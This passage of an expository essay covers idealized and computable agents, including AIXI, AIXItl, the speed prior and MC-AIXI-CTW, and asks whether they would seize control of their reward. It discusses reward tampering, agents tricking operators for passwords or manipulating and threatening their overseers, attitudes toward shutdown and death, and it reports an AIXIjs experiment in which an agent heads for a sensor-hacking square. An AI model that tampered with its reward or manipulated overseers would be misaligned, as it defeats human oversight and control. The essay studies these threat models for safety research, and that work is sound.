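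Supporters of the method also warn that an unbounded solution may assume away the hard part. Suppose an agent must decide whether to trust a successor it is about to build. With enough computing power it could simulate the successor exactly, but only if the agent is the larger of the two, which leaves out the interesting case of a successor more capable than its builder. Another pitfall is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a first test would expose may go unnoticed. The sceptic in Arbital's dialogue complains that anyone can claim an algorithm would be intelligent on a computer too large to build.

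Poe's mistake is good evidence that a person can be confused in this way, but weaker evidence that builders must clear up the confusion first. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, and it reached a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess, although its developers had not set out to solve chess. Soares and Fallenstein accept that applications have often come before theory, but they claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people. Chess can't settle whether they are right, because nobody's life depends on a chess program.

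### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Studying the perfect player reveals little about the errors that appear when a search stops early. For example, Shannon noticed that if the search stops just after White captures a queen, the evaluation puts White a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture.

This is an example of the horizon effect, in which a program misjudges a position because something important happens just beyond its depth limit. The effect can also make a program give up material to delay a loss it can't prevent. Suppose White's bishop is trapped and the program looks one move ahead for each side. After a quiet move, Black takes the bishop and the score falls by 3. If White instead gives check with a pawn and Black takes the pawn, the score falls by only 1, because the capture of the bishop is now beyond the depth limit. So the program gives up the pawn and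 then loses the bishop anyway.

Searching deeper moves the horizon but does not remove it. Shannon proposed following captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. This handles most exchanges but not slower problems. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, drew by building a fortress that Stockfish could not break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position at +7 in its own favour, when +3 already means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning.

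In some games, searching deeper makes the chosen move worse on average. Dana Nau and Don Beal found this around 1980 in artificial board-splitting games, and researchers call it search pathology. A simple example is a game with two moves in every position, in which White now has one winning move and one losing move. The program evaluates positions as won or lost, and each evaluation has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it searches only one move ahead, and chooses at random when both positions get the same evaluation, it picks the winning move 90 per cent of the time.

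Now let it look at Black's replies as well. After White's winning move, both replies leave White winning, so the program has to guess right twice to recognize the win. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After the losing move, one reply wins for Black and the other throws the win away. The program takes this move for a win if it misjudges the first reply and judges the second correctly, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Counting ties as coin tosses, it now picks the winning move with probability

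$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81 - 0.09) = 0.86$$

The table continues the calculation and compares this game with one in which White's first move alone decides the result.

| Single moves searched | Every wrong move changes the winner | First move settles the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 96.4% |

Minimax uses estimated values as if they were exact, so when it takes the minimum over many positions, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. If Black had 30 replies instead of two, and only one of them refuted White's losing move, searching two moves deep would find the right move only 52 per cent of the time. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that a later study by Nau and colleagues found the strongest pathology in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and evaluations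 with few distinct values.

Chess has many moves per position, yet deeper search has made chess programs stronger. In 1983, Judea Pearl attributed this mainly to traps, positions in which a blunder ends the game early. A program can recognise checkmate with certainty, so if Black's winning reply in the example is checkmate, the program never mistakes White's losing move for a win, and searching two moves deep succeeds 90.5 per cent of the time instead of 86. Neighbouring chess positions also tend to have related values, which makes the game more like the last column of the table.

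But chess is not entirely free of this problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions and used Stockfish to judge them. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move gave the advantage to the other side. Nau's group also found pathology in certain parts of chess. Looking further ahead never hurts if the search reaches the end of every game, but it can hurt once the program has to guess the outcome. Economists describe a similar problem in the theory of second best, where correcting one distortion can make matters worse while others remain.

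### The best program for the machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), start from the machine instead of the perfect player. They point out that a program that searches the whole tree would choose the best move but ignore the clock, and so lose on time. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

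Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on it in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. An agent whose program maximizes $V$ is called bounded-optimal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them must achieve the best expected results against a given set of opponents.

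One of their examples shows that the best choice of program depends on the machine's speed. One decision procedure has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and another has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a late decision is worth nothing. Multiplying each procedure's chance of finishing in time by its quality gives an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the faster one and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the slower one. On a machine twice as fast, the values are 0.375 and 0.455, so the slower procedure becomes the better choice.

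Chess programmers face the same trade-off. Ruoss and colleagues note that engines use evaluation networks designed for speed because the search has to evaluate many positions. Shannon also wanted a strategy suited to the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at recognizing patterns.

Russell and Subramanian also suspect that designs that would choose perfectly given enough time are poor starting points for practical ones, though they call this belief "unproven". Chess is a partial counterexample, since Stockfish still uses a form of minimax. But much of the later progress came from evaluating positions better and choosing better lines to search. The perfect player doesn't need to do either, so studying it could not have shown how to do them well.

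Bounded optimality doesn't require the agent to compute the best move, but it does require the designer to find the best program. The definition guarantees that such a program exists without providing a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian proved their results only for very simple agents, such as a mail sorter, and nobody has identified the best chess program for any ordinary computer.

### What made chess easier

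Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. His machine knows the rules from the start, whereas AIXI has to infer how its environment works from what it observes. No legal chess move alters the record of who won, so a search over legal moves cannot discover a way to tamper with the reward.

Failures also did little harm. The search pathology in the artificial games hurt nobody, and when a bad evaluation function lost a game, the programmers could play thousands more to find a better function.

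The ideal may also be harder to approximate outside chess. According to Arbital's dialogue, Solomonoff's predictor "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is". AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, still needs an enormous amount of computation.

The chess analogy supports stating an ideal solution to understand a problem, and sometimes basing a practical design on it. It does not guarantee that conclusions about the ideal will still hold once the idealizations are removed. Chess programmers could discover which conclusions failed by losing games, but researchers cannot safely learn by trial and error whether a powerful agent will take control of its reward. They have to rely more on argument and on tests with weaker systems.

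## AIXItl and the cost of making AIXI computable

Shannon made the perfect chess player practical by stopping its search early and estimating the rest. AIXI needs more than that, because no computer can evaluate its infinite sum over programs. To find out how AIXI would behave with limited computing power, one first has to define a version that a computer could run at all.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

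A function is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. It is limit-computable if some program produces an endless series of answers that converges to the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has come close. For example, whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable, because one can answer "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer is eventually right, but while the program is still running, "no" is only a guess.

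Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, require any ideal agent to be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it. They prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. If AIXI were computable, someone could write an environment that runs AIXI's program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent deviates. Because this environment would be computable, AIXI would give it some positive weight $w$. After receiving 0 for long enough, AIXI would expect almost no reward from following its own policy, but deviating would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

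Exact AIXI is not limit-computable either, and one reason is ties. Suppose two actions, left and right, are both worth exactly 0.6, and a procedure estimates their values more and more closely. Left may lead with 0.59, then right with 0.595, then left with 0.598, and so on forever. The procedure never settles on an action, even though either would do.

The difficulty disappears if the agent is allowed to fall short of the best value by a small margin, usually written ε. The procedure can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by, say, 0.01. In a tie, the gap between the estimates eventually stays below 0.01, so the choice stops changing. Allowing this margin makes a weaker kind of computation sufficient, so exact optimization and unlimited computation are not entirely separate idealizations.

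The other reason applies only to agents with an infinite horizon. Hutter's original definition for this case counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives almost no reward but lets the environment continue. An agent using the original definition would choose the second action, even though it would receive no further reward. If the definition counts every reward the agent receives, extending the horizon can only add to the total, and a procedure can approximate that total from below.

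| Agent with an infinite horizon | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, a computable probability distribution | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Two levels above | One level above |

The table gives the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter prove. Their lower bounds are less general. The proof that ties can prevent a finite-lifetime agent from being limit-computable uses a specially built environment instead of AIXI's mixture, and the corresponding proof for AIXI with an infinite horizon uses a specially chosen universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that agents that seek information instead of reward also have limit-computable versions within ε of optimal if their horizon is finite.

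AIXI's limit-computability helps little in practice. Hutter notes that the approximations to AIXI converge extremely slowly, and that we can never be sure they have reached the right action.

### How AIXItl works

Hutter first considered keeping AIXI's formula and restricting the mixture to environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run within $t$ steps. The resulting agent still plans by brute force and is guaranteed only to do as well as other brute-force planners. Given a reasonable amount of time, such a planner plays chess very poorly.

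AIXItl searches for a good agent program instead. Each candidate reads the history and outputs an action, along with an estimate of the total reward the agent can expect, under the full universal mixture, if it keeps following that candidate. AIXItl takes the action of the candidate with the highest estimate. A program could therefore win by outputting an enormous number, so AIXItl only admits programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed the true value.

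Nobody can compute the true value, but a program can establish a lower bound on it. In the earlier example with two levers, the left lever always pays 4, and the right lever pays 10 under the 3-bit environment program and nothing under the 2-bit one. With one pull to go, and without dividing by the total weight, left is worth 4 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 1.5 and right is worth 10 × 1/8 = 1.25. Suppose one candidate recommends left but has simulated only the 2-bit environment. It can safely claim 4 × 1/4 = 1, because rewards are never negative and other environments can only add to the total. If another candidate recommends right and has simulated the 3-bit environment, it can claim 1.25. AIXItl follows the higher claim and pulls right, although AIXI would pull left. A third candidate with enough time to simulate both environments could claim 1.5 for left, and AIXItl would then pull left too.

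The algorithm limits each candidate to $l$ bits in length and $t$ computing steps per cycle, and each proof to $l_P$ bits.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs for which it is.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Set a timer on the rest. If a program has not answered after $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and record a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.
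4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action that comes with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program that respects all three limits, including the limit on its proof. After any history, AIXItl follows a program whose claim is at least as high as that of any program the theorem covers. Hutter therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than these programs.

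AIXItl compares claims rather than rewards, so it does not select a program that chooses excellent actions but cannot justify them with a high claim. AIXItl may also drop a plan halfway, because a program is allowed to understate its value. A program can make a high claim in one cycle and claim 0 in the next, and another program then has to take over. Hutter compares this to continuing someone else's chess game, which is usually very difficult.

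### What it would cost

Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, because AIXItl may have to run nearly every program of up to $l$ bits. For $l = 100$ and $t$ = one million,

$$t\cdot 2^{l} = 10^6 \times 2^{100} \approx 10^6 \times 1.27\times 10^{30} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36}$$

A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years for one cycle, roughly three times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file. Adding 8 bits, or one more letter, would make each cycle 256 times as long.

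Finding the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. The search runs only once, but it takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. For a proof length $l_P$ of 1,000 bits, that is about $10^{307}$ steps. The code of AIXItl itself is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits.

AIXItl therefore shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this kind, but the design is unusable. MC-AIXI-CTW is an approximation that does run, but it departs much further from AIXI.

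### Other ways to limit computation

The speed prior limits what the agent believes instead of how it searches for actions. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derives it from the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than time $t$ to compute, even by the most efficient method, should be proportional to $1/t$. The algorithm for computing the prior runs programs in phases, each about twice as long as the last and with half the weight. A program whose output first appears in phase 20 gets no weight from the first 19 phases, so it keeps only $2^{-19}$ of its usual weight, and one whose output first appears in phase 30 keeps 1,024 times less than that.

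*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* points out that the speed prior makes universal prediction computable, though it still takes a lot of computation. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) combines the speed prior with AIXI's planning. Just computing the prior probability of one history takes on the order of $(nm)^4\,2^{nm}$ steps on an ordinary computer, where $m$ is the number of cycles and $n$ is the size of a message in bits. With 10-bit messages and 20 cycles, this is about $10^{69}$ steps. A quantum computer would remove the exponential growth in $n$ but not in $m$.

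An agent with a speed prior would probably still test where its reward comes from. In the example with the magic box and 1,000 cycles to go, the test was worthwhile if the camera hypothesis had a probability of at least about 1 in 670. If both hypotheses have equally long programs, the test stops being worthwhile under the speed prior only if the camera hypothesis takes some 670 times as long to compute as the other. That seems unlikely, because both hypotheses describe the same room with the same box and camera.

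Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, avoids fixed limits on program length and running time. His environment programs come from languages in which every program is certain to finish. He handles the infinite sum over programs with exact real arithmetic, which can compute the value of every action to any requested precision. Choosing between actions of equal value is still a problem, because comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama avoids such ties by randomizing the last digits of the prior probabilities, which makes the choice of action exactly computable with probability 1.

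The agent can no longer consider every computable environment, because no language of this kind contains them all. There is also no limit on how long a decision takes. Katayama's comparison with AIXItl seems to fit Hutter's time-limited mixture better, since AIXItl limits the length of agent programs and still measures their value estimates against the full universal mixture.

Researchers have more recently studied how an agent should spend limited computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance it can reach with different work budgets, given a fixed amount of information. A system with little grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a lot of work. AIXItl is an extreme case of grind, because it tries all short programs in every cycle. An agent with a work budget can do better by building things that make later tasks easier,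 such as a table of solved chess endgames, if they save more work than it takes to build and maintain them.

Limiting an agent's computation matters for safety because it gives the agent a reason to acquire computing power that the AIXI model cannot express. AIXI has no use for a faster computer because its computation is unlimited, but an agent with limited computation may gain a great deal from one. Whether it acts on that reason depends on its goals and on what it would have to give up for the hardware.

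### Locks and reward channels

Logical omniscience makes encryption useless against AIXI. In RSA, a common encryption method, anyone who can factor a large public number into its two primes can read the messages. Hutter points out that a very short program can do this, though extremely slowly. AIXI ignores running time, so it can decrypt a message almost as soon as it has the public number. Encrypting a password with RSA would not keep AIXI away from the memory that stores its rewards.

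Unlike AIXI, AIXItl could not break the encryption at any realistic scale. Hutter says no practical amount of setup time would let it find the factors. Encryption can therefore protect a reward channel from a computable agent, but not from one that tricks the operator into entering the password.

AIXItl's limits weaken the conclusion that a reward maximizer will take control of its reward. AIXItl will take control only if some program within those limits outputs a plan for doing so and can justify a higher claimed value for it than any program can for ordinary work. A 100-bit program could hardly describe a camera. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI, "in some sense", as its limits grow, so a small limit only delays the problem.

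Hutter doubted the conclusion for AIXI. He thought AIXI might hack its reward feedback but would probably resist, as most people resist hard drugs, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. But this argument doesn't apply to an agent that can secure its reward without endangering itself. Hutter was more worried that an agent smarter than the people who reward it could manipulate or threaten them.

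### Death as missing probability

Some environment programs never print the next percept, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. For example, if the only two possible percepts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions.

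A reward maximizer provably behaves as if death were a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 in every cycle. This zero follows from the fact that missing histories add nothing to the expected reward, so nobody has to program it into the agent.

Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent has ten cycles left, knows its environment, and can choose between three courses of action. The safe one pays 0.4 per cycle. The risky one pays 0.9 per cycle but has a 20 per cent chance of killing the agent at the start of each cycle. The third kills it at once. The risky course has an expected total of

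$$0.9 \times (0.8 + 0.8^2 + \cdots + 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.9 \times 3.57 \approx 3.21$$

Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the possible rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1.

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 | Rewards from −1 to 0, with death also lowered to −1 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Risky | 3.21 | −0.36 | −6.79 |
| Certain death | 0 | 0 | −10 |

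The agent plays safe in the first column, but in the second the whole order is reversed and it prefers immediate death. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what a reward maximizer chooses, because every course of action loses the same amount over a fixed number of cycles. Here the subtraction doesn't lower a dead agent's reward, so death becomes relatively better. The last column restores the original order by lowering the reward for death as well.

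Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and a positive reward is available, and seeks certain death if all rewards are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, since an agent that became capable enough would destroy itself instead of improving further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that computable agents may behave differently.

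AIXI is uncertain about its environment, and surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Compare the hypothesis that each cycle carries a 20 per cent risk of death with an otherwise identical one that carries no risk. The chance of surviving ten cycles is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, under the first and 1 under the second, so surviving them multiplies the odds in favour of the safe hypothesis by more than nine. Only death would be evidence of the risk, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Along the path it takes, its estimate of the chance of dying approaches zero even if the true risk never falls. It may still assign a high probability to dying from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

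### When the missing probability goes away

Most computable predictors produce probabilities that add up to 1, either by design or because someone normalizes them by dividing each by the total. In the example above, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Nothing is left to represent death unless the designers keep a penalty for the missing probability.

After normalization, the agent with the safe and risky courses switches to the risky one. It now expects to survive every cycle, so the risky course is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the safe one 4. If all rewards fall by 1, the risky course is worth −1 and the safe one −6, so the agent still takes the risk. An action that leads to certain death has no normalized value, because all its percepts have probability 0 and normalizing them would mean dividing by 0.

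With a normalized predictor, we therefore cannot state the claim that the range of rewards determines whether the agent avoids or seeks death. The tripwire also stops working, because negative rewards no longer make death attractive. Designers can add an explicit percept for shutdown, but the agent's attitude toward shutdown then depends on the reward they attach to that percept.

AIXItl differs because Hutter defined its claims without normalizing, so death still adds nothing to a claim. AIXItl therefore avoids certain death, provided one of its programs can justify a positive claim for doing something else. The other half of the conclusion can't be tested on Hutter's design because, as Katayama notes, it requires rewards that are not negative. With negative rewards, a program that ran out of time would receive a claim of 0 and outrank every program with a valid estimate.

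Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability has anything to do with death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops printing may be a predictor that has failed while the world goes on. On this reading, the missing 0.2 represents ignorance about which percept comes next, so the first percept's true probability could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

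An agent then needs a rule for choosing under ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that in cases like this one assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome still possible. Suppose the percept with probability 0.5 pays 1 and the percept with probability 0.3 pays 0. The missing 0.2 counts as 0, so the expected reward is 0.5, the same as if the missing part meant death. The two interpretations give different values if both rewards fall by 1. If the missing part means death, it still counts as 0, and the value is 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. If it means ignorance, it counts as −1, and the value is (0.3 + 0.2) × (−1) = −0.5, which is 1 less than before.

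Under this rule, shifting the rewards no longer makes the agent seek death. Wyeth and Hutter also obtain slightly better computability results for this rule than for ordinary expected utility. The conclusion of Martin and colleagues thus depends on how one interprets a gap in the mathematics, even for the uncomputable agent.

### Bargaining with someone who can read the code

Nate Soares of MIRI has raised a safety objection to the computable version, arguing that an agent like AIXItl could not bargain with a party that reads its code. Suppose a trader will deliver goods worth 10 to the agent, but only if the code shows that the agent will pay 3 afterwards. Once the goods have arrived, the agent is better off by 3 if it doesn't pay, assuming the choice has no later effects. AIXItl will then follow a program that recommends keeping the money, provided the program can justify its value estimate.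 The trader foresees this and delivers nothing, so the agent gets 0 instead of 7.

AIXItl cannot solve the problem by promising to pay, because its outputs do not change how it will choose later. Even with limited time and program length, it still treats itself as separate from the environment, as AIXI does, and cannot represent that someone else's behavior depends on its internal calculations.

Cole Wyeth replies that the objection applies to AIXItl, not to AIXI, which has no code for anyone to read, and that the result depends on how one approximates AIXI. He suggests a design in which an inner agent chooses which computations an outer part runs and observes the results, so that it could commit itself in a way that others can check. He adds that people would not do much better if a doctor treated only patients whose brain scans showed a particular pattern, and that such situations hardly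 ever arise.

Wyeth is right that the failure is specific to one design, and the claim cannot be expressed for AIXI itself. His comparison with people is less convincing, because others can copy and inspect software far more easily than a brain. His own suggestion is also only a sketch, and nobody has shown that an agent built that way would bargain successfully.

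## MC-AIXI-CTW: an approximation that runs

AIXItl is computable, but no computer will ever run it at a useful size. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduced the first substantial approximation of AIXI that did run, an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. Nobody builds today's leading AI systems this way, but the agent learned to play simple games on an ordinary workstation, so its behavior is documented.

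Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's sum over all programs with context-tree weighting, a fast method for predicting bits. They also replaced AIXI's exhaustive search with one that samples a few hundred futures.

### Predicting with suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the last few bits. The simplest tree ignores the past and always uses the same estimate. A tree of depth one keeps one estimate for the bit after a 0 and another for the bit after a 1. Deeper trees can look further back, either always or only in some cases, such as when the last bit was a 0.

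Each estimate comes from counting. If a context has been followed by $a$ zeros and $b$ ones so far, the estimated probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

With no data this is 1/2, and after three ones and no zeros it is 3.5/4, or 7/8.

Context-tree weighting averages over every tree up to a chosen depth. As in the universal mixture, a tree that takes $n$ bits to describe starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. Suppose the maximum depth is one and the sequence so far is 0101010. The first bit serves only as context, which leaves six bits to predict. The two possible trees each take one bit to describe.

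| | Tree that ignores the past | Tree that looks at the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability it gave the six bits | 5/1,024 | 25/256 |
| Weight after the six bits | 1/21 | 20/21 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

The tree that uses the last bit as context has recorded only ones after a 0 and only zeros after a 1. It assigned each group of three a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, and so 25/256 to both together, which is 20 times the other tree's probability. The combined probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/21 × 1/2 + 20/21 × 7/8 = 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

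There are 5 trees of depth two or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. At depth 96, which the agent used in five of its nine tests, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits. The method never lists them. For every context $n$ it stores

$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}K_n + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{n0}P_{n1}$$

where $K_n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to the bits seen in that context, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the stored values for the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that go on. (At the maximum depth, $P_n$ is just $K_n$.) In the example, the value for the empty context is 1/2 × 5/1,024 + 1/2 × 25/256, which is exactly the weighted average of the two trees. A new bit changes one context at each depth, so a tree of depth 96 needs only 97 updates.

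To use context tree weighting in an agent, Veness and colleagues wrote the whole history of actions, observations and rewards as bits. The agent predicts each bit of the percept, meaning the observation and the reward, with a separate context tree. It uses its own actions as context but does not predict them.

Unlike AIXI's mixture, this mixture can only learn regularities that show up in the recent past. If every thousandth cycle gave double the reward and nothing in the last 96 bits indicated that such a cycle was next, the agent could never learn the rule. Veness and colleagues also say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

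### Planning by sampling

In the Pac-Man test, the agent has 4 actions and receives 24-bit percepts, so one cycle has $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, possible combinations of action and percept. Four cycles have about $2 \times 10^{31}$ possible futures. During training, the agent sampled only 500 of these before each move.

In each sample, the search picks actions by a rule similar to the one in Leela Chess Zero, but without a network's initial ratings. The context trees generate the percepts by drawing each bit at random with its predicted probability. When the sample reaches a situation new to the search, it picks actions at random up to the planning horizon. The search then uses the rewards to update the average for every action along the way. With unlimited samples, the averages would converge to the values that exact planning gives for the same model and horizon.

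A short horizon gives AIXI less reason to explore, because new information has to increase reward within a few moves. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man, the share of random actions fell from almost 100 per cent at first to about 37 per cent after 100,000 cycles and about 8 per cent after 250,000.

### What the agent learned

Eight of the nine tests were small problems. In Tiger, for example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door to the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, that answer is 97 per cent likely to be correct, and opening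 a door has an expected value of about 6.7. In Extended Tiger, the agent must stand up to open a door but can hear the tiger only while sitting.

Veness and colleagues measured the scores by switching off the random actions and averaging over 5,000 cycles. The last column below shows roughly how many past cycles the model can use, calculated by dividing the tree depth by the number of bits per cycle.

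| Test | Cycles of training | Average reward per cycle | Cycles planned ahead | Past cycles in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 10 | 11 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 8 | 9 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 5 | 9 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 12 | 24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 0.60 | 9 | 3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 4 | 5 |
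| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 2 | 5 |
| Pac-Man | up to about 250,000 | rose with training | 4 | 4 |

All the scores except Pac-Man's are optimal or nearly optimal. The agent matched or beat two other learning programs on all eight small problems, though it needed up to 12.6 seconds of search per move.

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with only three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. The opponent played a Nash strategy, against which the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round on average. The agent reached this limit (its 0.06 is rounded), but it took five million cycles.

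Pac-Man was much harder. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent moved through a 17 × 17 maze without a map, saw ghosts only in its direct line of sight and could smell food up to four squares away. It learned to avoid walls, find food and flee ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. More training and more search both improved its score.

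### Could it have taken control of its reward?

An agent will take control of its reward only if its model can represent the reward process as something its actions can change and its search can find a plan to change it.

In all nine tests, the model can represent ordinary effects of actions on reward, such as the penalty of 100 for opening the wrong door. But no test includes an action that changes how the reward is calculated or delivered. In the cheese maze, for example, the mouse gets 10 for finding the cheese and cannot change that amount. The model therefore has no such action to represent, and the first condition fails in every test.

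The search could find such a plan in some of the tests but not others. Suppose someone added a secret code to each test, six particular moves in a row that set the reward to its maximum from then on, and the agent's model had already learned it. The code would fit within the planning horizon in the 4 × 4 grid, tic-tac-toe and the two mazes, but it would be too long in both Tiger problems, rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and Pac-Man. Even where the code fits, the search could miss it. The grid has four actions, which gives 4,096 sequences of six moves, and 500 random samples would include the right one only about 11 per cent of the time.

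On the Extended Tiger problem, Veness and colleagues replaced their search with a simpler one that tries each first action but does not build a tree of later choices. With the same amount of training and number of samples, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

The nine tests give the agent no way to tamper with its reward, so its good behavior in them is no evidence against the conclusion that reward maximizers seize their reward. An experiment could refute that conclusion only if the agent could tamper, had learned what tampering does, and could find a plan for doing it, but still did the task instead.

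Part of the argument also has no counterpart in the design of MC-AIXI-CTW. In the magic box example, the agent held up a piece of paper because it had two hypotheses about where its reward came from. Suppose MC-AIXI-CTW were in that room, and the number reached it only as its reward. Before it has held up the paper, the trees that ignore this action predict the usual reward. The trees that take the action into account have no data on it, so they give every reward bit a probability of 1/2. None of the trees predicts that the reward will match the number on the paper. The agent might still try holding up the paper, but only as it might try any other new action. Its trees could then learn that the reward goes up after this action, which would give the agent good reason to repeat it.

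So we cannot express, for MC-AIXI-CTW, the claim that the agent will deliberately test where its reward comes from. We can still claim that it will keep tampering once it has stumbled on a way to do so, but this claim is weaker because it now depends on the agent's memory, horizon and luck.

In Pac-Man, the agent avoids ghosts because it loses 50 points when caught, so this behavior doesn't show whether it would resist being switched off. Being caught only restarts the game, and the agent keeps receiving percepts. Its model also can't represent the agent's own end as missing probability, because the probabilities from context-tree weighting always add up to 1.

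### A grid world with a reward switch

John Aslanides built an environment in which an approximation of AIXI could tamper with its reward. The experiment appears in *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016), which presents a collection of AIXI-like agents that run in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports further experiments with the same software but does not include the one on tampering.

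The agents live in a maze on a square grid, usually 10 × 10. They can move in four directions or stand still, and they sense only which of the neighbouring squares are walls. Walking over an empty square gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. One square contains a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 in each cycle but otherwise looks like any empty square. The agents use the same kind of sampled search as MC-AIXI-CTW, typically with 600 samples and a horizon of six moves, but they don't use context-tree weighting. In the simplest version, the agent knows everything about the maze except where the dispenser is, so it has one hypothesis per square.

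For the tampering experiment, Aslanides added a square that lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later percept shows a reward of about $9 \times 10^{15}$, the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle. This is about 120 trillion times the dispenser's average reward. The agent at first looked for the dispenser as usual. As soon as the special square came within six moves, the agent went straight there and stopped seeking the dispenser.

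This agent met both conditions and did what the theory predicts. But it headed for the square before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the square's effect. The demonstration does not show whether an agent would discover such an effect for itself, which Ring and Orseau also assumed. It does show that a short horizon only delays tampering, because an agent that wanders for other reasons may come close enough to the square by accident.

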